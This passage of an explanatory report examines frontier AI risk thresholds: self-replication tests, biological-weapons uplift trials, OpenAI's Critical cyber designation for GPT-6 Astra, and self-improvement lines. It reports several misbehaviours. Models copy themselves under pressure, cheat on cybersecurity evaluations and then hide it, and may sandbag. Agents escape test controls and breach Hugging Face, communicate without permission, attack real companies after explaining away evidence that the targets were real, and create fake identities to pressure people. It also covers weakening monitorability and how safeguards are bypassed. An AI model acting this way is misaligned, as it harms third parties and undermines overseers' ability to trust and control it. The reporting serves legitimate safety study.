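A model that is able to replicate won't necessarily try to. UK AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts by late 2025. But Air and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when they had access to a cluster of machines and were under pressure to keep a service running. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a similar test, in which an automatic process keeps shutting down parts of the service that an agent has to maintain. Such tests are hard to interpret, because making more copies may simply be a sensible way to do the job.

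Anthropic and OpenAI have changed their safety policies so that a better score on a replication test no longer obliges either company to do anything. Anthropic's policy originally made autonomous replication a trigger for stronger safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a category that it studies but that no longer delays a release. One can defend these decisions, since a copy is harmless in itself and both companies still test for hacking.

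### How tests mislead

A test becomes less useful when models pass nearly all of it. By May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were succeeding almost every time on the longest tasks in UK AISI's set of narrow cybersecurity tests, even though the institute had capped the amount of text a model could process on each task. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that the longest of these tasks would take a human expert 12 hours, so the institute could not tell where the models would start to fail. Such a test can still show that a model is above some level, but it can't show that the model is below a higher one, which a developer needs to show to rule an ability out.

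Weak elicitation makes models look less capable than they are, while cheating can make them look better at the intended task than they are. UK AISI tested five leading models in 475 cybersecurity runs each, and all five tried to cheat, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some looked up answers online, and others attacked systems that had nothing to do with the task. When the testers asked, the models admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. A tester who discards the runs that involved cheating may lose evidence of danger, because getting past a restriction is also a kind of hacking skill.

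A model might also do badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging. UK AISI has confirmed that models can do this when told to. It found no clear case of a model doing so without being told to in more than 2,700 records of past tests, though its method relied partly on models revealing their intentions in their written reasoning. This kind of check is becoming less reliable, as models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AISI, December 2026) also found that many of the properties that help people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected. A good result is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been two years ago.

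Most of these problems are worse when developers judge themselves. A company decides how much effort to put into elicitation, so it can get a reassuring result without cheating, just by stopping a little early. Some companies have published results that were awkward for them, including Anthropic's on household devices. But when a company reports that it found nothing, outsiders usually can't tell how hard it looked.

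Toh and Jain compare three possible judges. Developers are fast, but nobody independent checks their work. Regulators have authority, but fixed legal thresholds are coarse and slow to change. Toh and Jain prefer independent evaluation bodies such as the national AI safety institutes. These bodies need access to models before release and staff who can run difficult tests. Few countries are ready for this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reviewed 24 countries and found that most had set up institutions to govern AI but were weaker at testing models and verifying what developers told them.

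## The biological weapons line

In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all strengthened their safeguards against biological weapons as a precaution, although none had demonstrated that a model could help a novice make one. Researchers have since published a large laboratory trial, and the models have improved greatly, so the evidence is now better, but it is mixed.

### Help for novices and help for experts

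OpenAI and Anthropic each set two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The lower one covers helping people who have basic training make existing weapons, and the upper one covers helping skilled people make new ones.

| Company | Novices and known weapons | Experts and new weapons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats" | Critical: enabling an expert "to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or making a biological threat from start to finish "without human intervention" |
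| Anthropic | CB-1: the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" obtain and deploy weapons that could be catastrophic | CB-2: the ability to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to new weapons of this kind |

"Counterfactual assistance" is another name for uplift. OpenAI measures it against the tools available in 2021, before chatbots were in wide use, so competitors' models don't affect the comparison. OpenAI's novice has a basic relevant technical background, and Anthropic's example of a novice is someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

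If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs them during development, and its policy is to halt development until it has specified those safeguards. High is therefore an ordinary capability threshold, while Critical is close to a red line, although adequate safeguards could still end the halt.

Both lower thresholds depend on a vague word, "meaningful" or "significantly", and neither company defines it with a number. If a model made a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed, careful people could disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

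### Why the line is at uplift

A useful rule on biological weapons would depend on whether a model changes what people manage to do. Banning models that have learned dangerous biology would be of little use, because every capable model has learned a good deal of it from public papers. A model could make a difference even without secret information. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, argues in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that typing a question and getting a full answer is very different from hunting for the pieces and probably failing.

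Knowledge tests are a poor guide to uplift, because people without training may get much less help from a model than its score suggests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on laboratory problems in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports scores on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about experiments that have gone wrong. Leading experts averaged 22% and the latest models 55% to 61%, but novices who could consult a model scored only 28%. The novices had somewhat older models, which probably explains part of the gap. They may also not have known what to ask or which answers to doubt.

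Many biologists think that hands-on skill is the main remaining obstacle, even for someone with good advice, because a textbook can't teach anyone to see why a delicate experiment failed. Olvera adds in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that a weapon requires many steps to succeed in sequence. Olvera argues that AI helps a lot with finding information and planning, but that most of the steps are physical.

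Even so, small improvements at every step can multiply into a large uplift, as in the invented example of the epidemic. Automation could also make manual skill less important. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. Making a protein is a long way from making a weapon, and few would-be attackers have a robotic laboratory. But OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that, once connected to equipment, could make a biological threat by itself.

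### The precautions of 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required it to treat a threshold as reached if it could not rule the ability out. The threshold for novices, then called CBRN-3, also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. According to a summary of the model's *System card*, Anthropic could not rule out this level of uplift, so it released Opus 4 under its "ASL-3" safeguards. These had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the model's weights from thieves other than states.

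Anthropic had some evidence to support its concern. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares studies of this kind, lists a controlled trial that found an uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. In a laboratory trial the same year, Anthropic found no evidence of uplift, but only eight people took part.

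In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models, even without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe biological risks. But from the middle of the year it treated its models as High, although it had no definitive evidence that they met its definition of that level.

### What people achieved with a model

The best evidence about novices comes from a trial that summer, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a working laboratory. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had none of the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants spent up to 39 four-hour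 sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the people who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced each one.

Four people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI. None of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. The AI group also got further before failing and did better at 21 of the 22 tracked stages.

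Hong and colleagues then pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% range runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have made novices anywhere from a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely.

The range is wide because the work was harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but only about 6% of all participants did. With so few successes, the trial had a 64% chance of failing to detect a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

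A chatbot's inability to teach manual skill, a common explanation for the result, may explain only part of it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which supports that explanation, but novices were much better than the researchers had expected at growing cells, a task that supposedly depends on manual skill. SecureBio and the think tank RAND later analysed the participants' conversations and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to Homeland Security Newswire. This makes the trial less reassuring about newer models, because a better model can correct bad advice more easily than it can teach manual skill.

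The effect was much larger when novices worked only on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers eight sets of tasks and 57 people. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English or philosophy and answered written questions over two months. The other 47 could program and typically did one longer task each. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Scale Labs, which helped run the study, reports that novices with AI outperformed trained experts on several sets of tasks.

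| Study | Participants | Result | What it leaves open about a real attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's laboratory trial, 2025 | 8 | No evidence of uplift | Whether eight people were too few to reveal an effect |
| Pilot laboratory trial, 2025 | 10, half of them with AI | A trend in favour of AI | Whether the trend was chance |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 | No significant difference in finishing the core tasks | The effect of newer models, and the work of getting materials, setting up a laboratory, joining the steps together and releasing the agent |
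| Scale Labs and partners, 2026 | 57 | 4.16 times the accuracy | Whether anyone could carry out the work in a laboratory |

In a more recent trial, the developer Reflection gave novices five hours to plan a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, using either its own model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that people with Beam produced lower-scoring plans. This is some evidence that releasing Beam would add little to the danger from models already available. But nobody in the comparison worked without AI, so the trial doesn't measure how much either model helps beyond what a search engine provides. Reflection has also begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

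### Moving the upper threshold

Anthropic (2026) revised its upper threshold in version 3.3 of its policy, dated 26 May 2026, as part of a wider rewrite. The stated aim was "to better track the threat model of concern". Under the earlier wording, a model crossed the line if it could significantly help threat actors obtain and deploy weapons of this class. A model now crosses the line if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a small number of world-leading experts.

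Two days later, Anthropic applied the new wording in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, calling the change a clarification. Critics replied, correctly, that it made the threshold harder to reach. In June, Anthropic decided that its next model, Claude Mythos 5, did not cross the upper line, but described this as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which might well have counted as crossing the line under the earlier wording.

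The new threshold is defensible, because a model that saves experts time is less dangerous than one that replaces people almost nobody can hire. But Anthropic changed the threshold only weeks before it had a model for which the difference mattered, so outsiders have less reason to treat "not crossed" as a fixed standard.

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 in September better show how large the remaining gap is. Experts in biological weapons defence and related fields rated the help they got on a scale from 0 to 4. The median score from biologists was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any model a 4, the level of a world-leading specialist. The model rarely produced new ideas, got some quantities wrong by a factor of ten, and gave figures that turned out to be guesses. Users who knew enough to challenge it caught more of these errors.

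In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three did not. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and one non-specialist beat a specialist on every measure. This is uncomfortably close to what the upper threshold describes, although the task was defensive and nobody had to make the plan work.

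In November Anthropic again decided that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the line. In company results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their plans without the model, compared with 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what score would have led to a different one. After reviewing the September decision, the group MCNAIR urged Anthropic to develop new tests with outsiders and commission independent risk assessments.

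Precautions for the lower threshold have become routine. Anthropic sells its newest model in two versions. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser restrictions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) describes "trust-based access" to a life sciences model, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate biological tests for High and Critical.

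These precautions also inconvenience people who mean no harm. An earlier version of Fable often switched to a weaker model when users asked about symptoms or medical test results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company cut such switches by about 85%.

### Precaution and proof

Models have arguably crossed the lower line even if one ignores the companies' decisions in 2025. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) relays the accounts of experts who test chatbots for AI companies, including the Stanford microbiologist David Relman, who said a chatbot had answered dangerous questions he "hadn't thought to ask it". The on-screen study also found that models gave a large advantage over the internet, and OpenAI sets its threshold relative to the tools of 2021. The Active Site trial used models from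 mid-2025, which are now well behind the frontier.

The case against is that nobody has publicly shown a novice using AI to do laboratory work they could not have done without it. Relman is an expert who can tell good advice from bad, which a novice may not be able to do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic say that the answers reflect public information and don't enable real-world harm, although all three have an interest in saying so. Adding safeguards because a test was inconclusive also reflects the test's limits. Anthropic still only "conservatively" treats its models as having crossed CB-1, and wrote in September that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes.

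*The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, published by Homeland Security Newswire, reports that there is no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project or released a pathogen. The absence of attacks is weak evidence either way about how near humanity is to the line, because such attacks were very rare before AI. Few people want to carry one out, and those who do seldom have the skill. A model could provide much of the missing skill for years before anyone used it in an attack.

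The models that prompted the precautions of 2025 had probably not crossed the lower line. The strongest models of late 2026, with their safeguards removed, probably have. There is perhaps a two in three chance that they would significantly help someone with a science degree who was trying to make a known weapon. The odds are lower for cheaper models such as Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic judged in June, with some uncertainty, that Sonnet 5 gave limited uplift to people without the necessary skills. A laboratory trial of current models, at least as large as Active Site's, could substantially raise or lower these odds.

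Models have probably not reached the upper line yet, but it would not be surprising if one did in 2027. Anthropic found the decision difficult in June, and its later models have been modestly better. Their main weaknesses are poor judgement and a lack of new ideas, which developers want to fix because they also hold back ordinary science. This estimate is less certain than the one for novices, because most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own tests and the company has not published what score would count as crossing the line.

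## The cyberattack line

AI companies strengthened their safeguards against biological weapons without being sure that any model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI has been more definite about cyberattacks. In September 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so.

### Two ways to reach Critical

A flaw in a piece of software can let an outsider do things its makers never intended, such as reading other people's files. An exploit is a program or technique that takes advantage of a flaw. Attackers especially value a "zero-day", a flaw the makers don't yet know about, because nobody has had a chance to fix it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which is enough to make a model Critical:

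- the model can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working exploits, without human help;
- the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, when someone gives it only a broad goal.

A model that could break into almost any system but could not work out what to do next would meet only the first condition. Neither condition contains a number, so OpenAI has to judge how many systems count as "many" and how much protection makes a system "hardened".

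OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists concrete harms that motivate the threshold: an exploit that could spread by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

Scores on hacking exercises rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). OpenAI began planning as though every new model could reach High, the lower level, and in February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High. OpenAI would release a Critical model if it judged the safeguards sufficient. It had already loosened its original 2023 rule when Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe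 to release.

### From "cannot rule out" to release

On 7 August 2026, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on Astra unless the work met stricter security rules, which included isolated test environments and stronger protection for the weights. Automatic monitors began checking Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it worked as an agent. OpenAI also told the White House it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

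OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a wider slowdown. For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of development over safety concerns.

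The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. When the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

It is hard to tell how much of the slowdown came from the threshold. OpenAI models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week pause to that incident, but the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The threshold more clearly led to the extra monitoring of Astra and the suspension of work that broke the new rules, since both began with the announcement of 7 August.

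OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and announced on 1 September that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. Confirming this interrupted very little work, because OpenAI had already paused the work when it could not rule the ability out. It released the model with safeguards on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. OpenAI's leadership made the decision after an internal advisory group recommended the release.

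### How strong the evidence was

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. It did so even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tested. But these flaws were public, so Astra's training data may have included descriptions of them. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then exploited a different published flaw from memory.

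OpenAI therefore built a new test set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the software much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. These are stronger evidence than the perfect score because Astra couldn't have memorised them. OpenAI was reporting both to the software's maintainers.

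In a separate assessment, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a widely used browser and an operating system to attack in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer its research. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, and it needed another 12 hours to break the official release. It defeated the operating system's protections within 12 hours.

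The security company Irregular also tested Astra. The table combines its results with two of OpenAI's other tests.

| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench (OpenAI) | Work out how programs function without seeing their source code, in up to four tries | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench (OpenAI) | Break software similar to some that OpenAI uses internally | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
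| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete a long attack at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and neither model solved any of its seven "Elite" challenges. These results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's, since the threshold concerns hardened systems. Test conditions may explain part of the difference, because OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents for its expert assessments, while Irregular tested it without public internet access. The two companies may also define "fully hardened" differently.

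OpenAI's summary of the finding follows the first condition, which requires success against "many" hardened systems. Its published expert assessments cover one browser and one operating system. Irregular's tests add phones and cloud databases, but not fully hardened ones. Astra had clearly become much better at finding and exploiting unknown flaws, but whether it met the exact wording of the threshold was a matter of judgement. OpenAI chose the cautious answer, which is reasonable because wrongly deciding that a model falls below the threshold could do far more harm than wrongly deciding that it meets it.

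### What the safeguards leave open

In one safeguard test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other AI models had written these requests to trick OpenAI's earlier models, so Sol's result doesn't mean it would comply with 41% of ordinary requests. To check whether the improvement would carry over to unfamiliar tricks, OpenAI took half the requests from an attacking model it had not used in Astra's training.

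The remaining 8.5% still matters because attackers can try again. If ten differently worded requests each had an 8.5% chance of succeeding, at least one would get through about 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, though, and the test didn't include OpenAI's other defences, such as classifiers that block dangerous answers and bans for suspicious accounts. Four outside companies that attacked the whole set of safeguards found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass. OpenAI found new ones in its own searches and added protections against them.

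Astra's most advanced abilities are still available to vetted security workers, who need them to find flaws before attackers do. Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a working demonstration of an exploit under its default settings and 92% under the special access that OpenAI calls Daybreak Blue. The safeguards therefore depend heavily on OpenAI vetting people well and on those people keeping their accounts secure.

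The other danger is that Astra might attack something without any malicious user. OpenAI tested for this with very hard hacking tasks that the model could cheat on by breaking into the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable everywhere. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. The monitors run alongside the model's work, so it could do harm before they stop it.

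### Models that broke into real systems

The finding about Astra mattered more because other models had recently attacked real companies. During an OpenAI hacking test on 8 July, some models with reduced safeguards got past the company's controls and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of the systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

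OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, 11 days after this episode began, and disclosed its role on 21 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack.

OpenAI (2026) called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident". It judged that the models had been "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had gone to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. OpenAI conceded in its later technical report that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Its agents had already reached the internet without permission in May. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said OpenAI had no malicious intent, The Record reported.

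An internal research model, never intended for release, carried out most of the breach, together with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took no part. OpenAI had rated Sol only High and had not designated the research model Critical. So models that OpenAI had not placed over the line had already used unknown flaws to break into a real company, without anyone asking them to.

The breach led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The models had been instructed to break into fictional targets and told that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had built the tests.

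In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the third, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real. These models mostly used basic techniques, so the incidents are better evidence of what models tend to do than of how skilled they are.

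In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that the models had believed, perhaps reasonably, that everything they found was part of a simulation. On 9 September, after finding a fourth incident, from January, and studying the first three more closely, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned. It said the models had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had recklessly kept going.

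Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. When researchers reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the model was on the real internet, it noted that it might do harm but usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic did not find that any of the models had tried to hide their actions or pursued a goal beyond the assigned task.

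Anthropic reversed its judgement within six weeks, which is a reason to treat a developer's first account of its own model's behaviour with caution. To its credit, Anthropic published the correction and gave METR wide access to investigate independently.

Other testers had similar problems. Meta disclosed that one of its models hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured the model's internet access, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). In a test by UK AISI, Mythos 5 created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious changes to an open-source project. UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), so better isolation alone would not have prevented this.

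### Where Anthropic's Mythos models stand

Anthropic restricts its Mythos models for much the same reason, though it has not labelled them Critical, which is OpenAI's term. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations that secure important software, through Project Glasswing. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5 in June, its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* described the model as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any in the world. That claim predates Astra, which came out three months later.

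Anthropic released the same underlying model to the public under the name Fable 5, with safeguards that detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. Mythos 5.1, released in September, was the company's most capable model for cyberattack at the time, and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. The incidents had meanwhile led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low".

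The restrictions are meant to give defenders what Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* calls a "window of time" to find and fix flaws before similar models reach malicious people. Some less advanced abilities are already widespread. After someone reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

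### Whether the harm arrived

Nobody has publicly traced an attack on the scale of OpenAI's three scenarios to Astra. For smaller attacks, the best evidence comes from public catalogues of software flaws and from companies that track which ones attackers use. The security company VulnCheck found evidence that attackers began exploiting 495 flaws in the first half of 2026. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) compares this with the number of new flaws and with earlier periods. The figure for early 2025 in the first row comes from VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*.

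| Measure | Earlier | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exploited flaws as a share of newly published ones | 1.9% (first half of 2025) | 1.4% |
| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication | 194 (2025) | About 200 |
| Exploited flaws that attackers were using by the day of publication | 28.9% (2025) | 23.4% |
| Median time from publication to evidence of exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days |

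The share fell because the number of published flaws rose by 45% from the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited flaws rose by only 10%. Another security company, Rapid7, found the same pattern in the second quarter. Disclosures of severe flaws doubled in a year to 8,539, but the number newly exploited stayed at about 40.

Flaws that AI helped find don't seem unusually dangerous either. Garrity identified 1,061 of them, and attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. That is almost the same as the share for all flaws.

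But these figures stop in June, before OpenAI had assessed Astra. In July, APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) reported a forecast of about 66,000 published flaws for the whole year, more than 46% above the original forecast.

A steady share is less reassuring when the total is growing this quickly. If the number of published flaws doubled and attackers still exploited 1.4% of them, they would exploit about 165 a month, up from about 83. Exploitation can also rise sharply without models like Astra. Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed severe flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

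Counts of exploited flaws also measure ordinary cybercrime much better than they measure catastrophe. One attack on a payment system could cause more damage than hundreds of hacked websites while adding only one flaw to the count.

### Three explanations

The safeguards may have worked. Attackers can't freely use the full abilities of Astra or Mythos, and the known break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models happened in tests without the usual protections. Both companies later concluded that the safeguards on their released products would have stopped their main incidents. But the exploited share has been falling since the second half of 2023, when it was 2.7%, so safeguards added in 2026 can't explain most of the decline. Outsiders also can't see how many serious attacks the safeguards have blocked.

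OpenAI may instead have set the line too low, so that models crossed it well before they could cause severe harm. Attackers rarely need a brilliant new exploit. A third of the flaws they began using in early 2026 were in content management systems, the software behind many websites, and many of those were in WordPress add-ons. If criminals already have more usable flaws than they can exploit, a model that finds better ones may not help them much. Garrity thinks the evidence so far shows that AI's impact is "real but modest" and that people have overhyped its role.

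This is plausible for ordinary crime, but less so for the disasters OpenAI had in mind, which would probably require breaking into well-protected systems. But as a guard against models acting on their own, the line was arguably too high. In the Hugging Face breach, unreleased models and one rated High did real damage before OpenAI had designated any model Critical, and a threshold meant to get safeguards in place should be reached before the harm occurs.

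The third explanation, that the harm is delayed, fits the timing best. By early December, Astra had been public for only three months. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its publication, and Garrity thinks it is too early to tell whether exploitation will catch up with discovery. The most capable models are also still under their developers' control. That will change if someone steals one, or if a developer releases a comparable model whose safeguards users can remove.

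Restricting access mainly buys time, so safeguards that only cause delay can still be effective. It is unclear whether defenders are using that time well enough. Anthropic announced more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing in May, but Garrity could trace only 126 of them to published flaws by midyear. Anthropic's public ledger of these findings still held only its original 1,611 entries, although more than 150 findings had passed the company's disclosure deadline. These counts may miss some repairs, but AI is probably finding flaws much faster than people are fixing them.

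The most likely explanation is therefore that the harm is delayed, partly because of the safeguards. This can be properly tested once attackers can use a model as capable as Astra without restrictions. If a year then passes with no clear rise in serious attacks, OpenAI probably did set the line too low.

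## The self-improvement line

The lines on biological weapons and cyberattacks cover harm that a model could help cause directly. Automated AI research does no harm by itself, but many researchers worry about it most because it could push models past all the other lines faster than anyone can test them. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that some economic models predict it would compress many years of progress at the current rate into months.

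Faster progress quickly makes warning lines useless. In the earlier invented example, ability grew about 2.8-fold in the 150 days a developer could need to notice that a model had passed the warning line and prepare new safeguards. If AI doubled the speed of progress, ability would grow 8-fold in that time. At five times the speed, it would grow about 180-fold, and a developer whose threshold is a 40-hour project would have to set the warning line at a 13-minute task, which current models passed long ago. The developer could test more often, but people would still need time to design safeguards and check that they work.

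### Two companies' definitions

OpenAI tracks self-improvement alongside biological weapons and cyberattack, with the same two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a new generation of models in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

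An earlier version of Anthropic's policy put the line at two years of progress in one. The company estimated that "effective" scale, which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the training methods, had been growing about 35-fold a year. Growth multiplies, so two years of it come to:

35 × 35 = 1,225

Anthropic rounded this to a 1,000-fold increase in one year. The version that took effect in July 2026 keeps the doubled rate of progress but no longer ties it to that figure. In its example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for 9-fold progress overall, so doubling the rate would give 81-fold progress in a year.

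Under the July wording, Anthropic treats its threshold as met in either of two cases. One is that its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

- Anthropic observes *or expects* double the rate of progress, compared both with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models;
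- the automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or computing power;
- the trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

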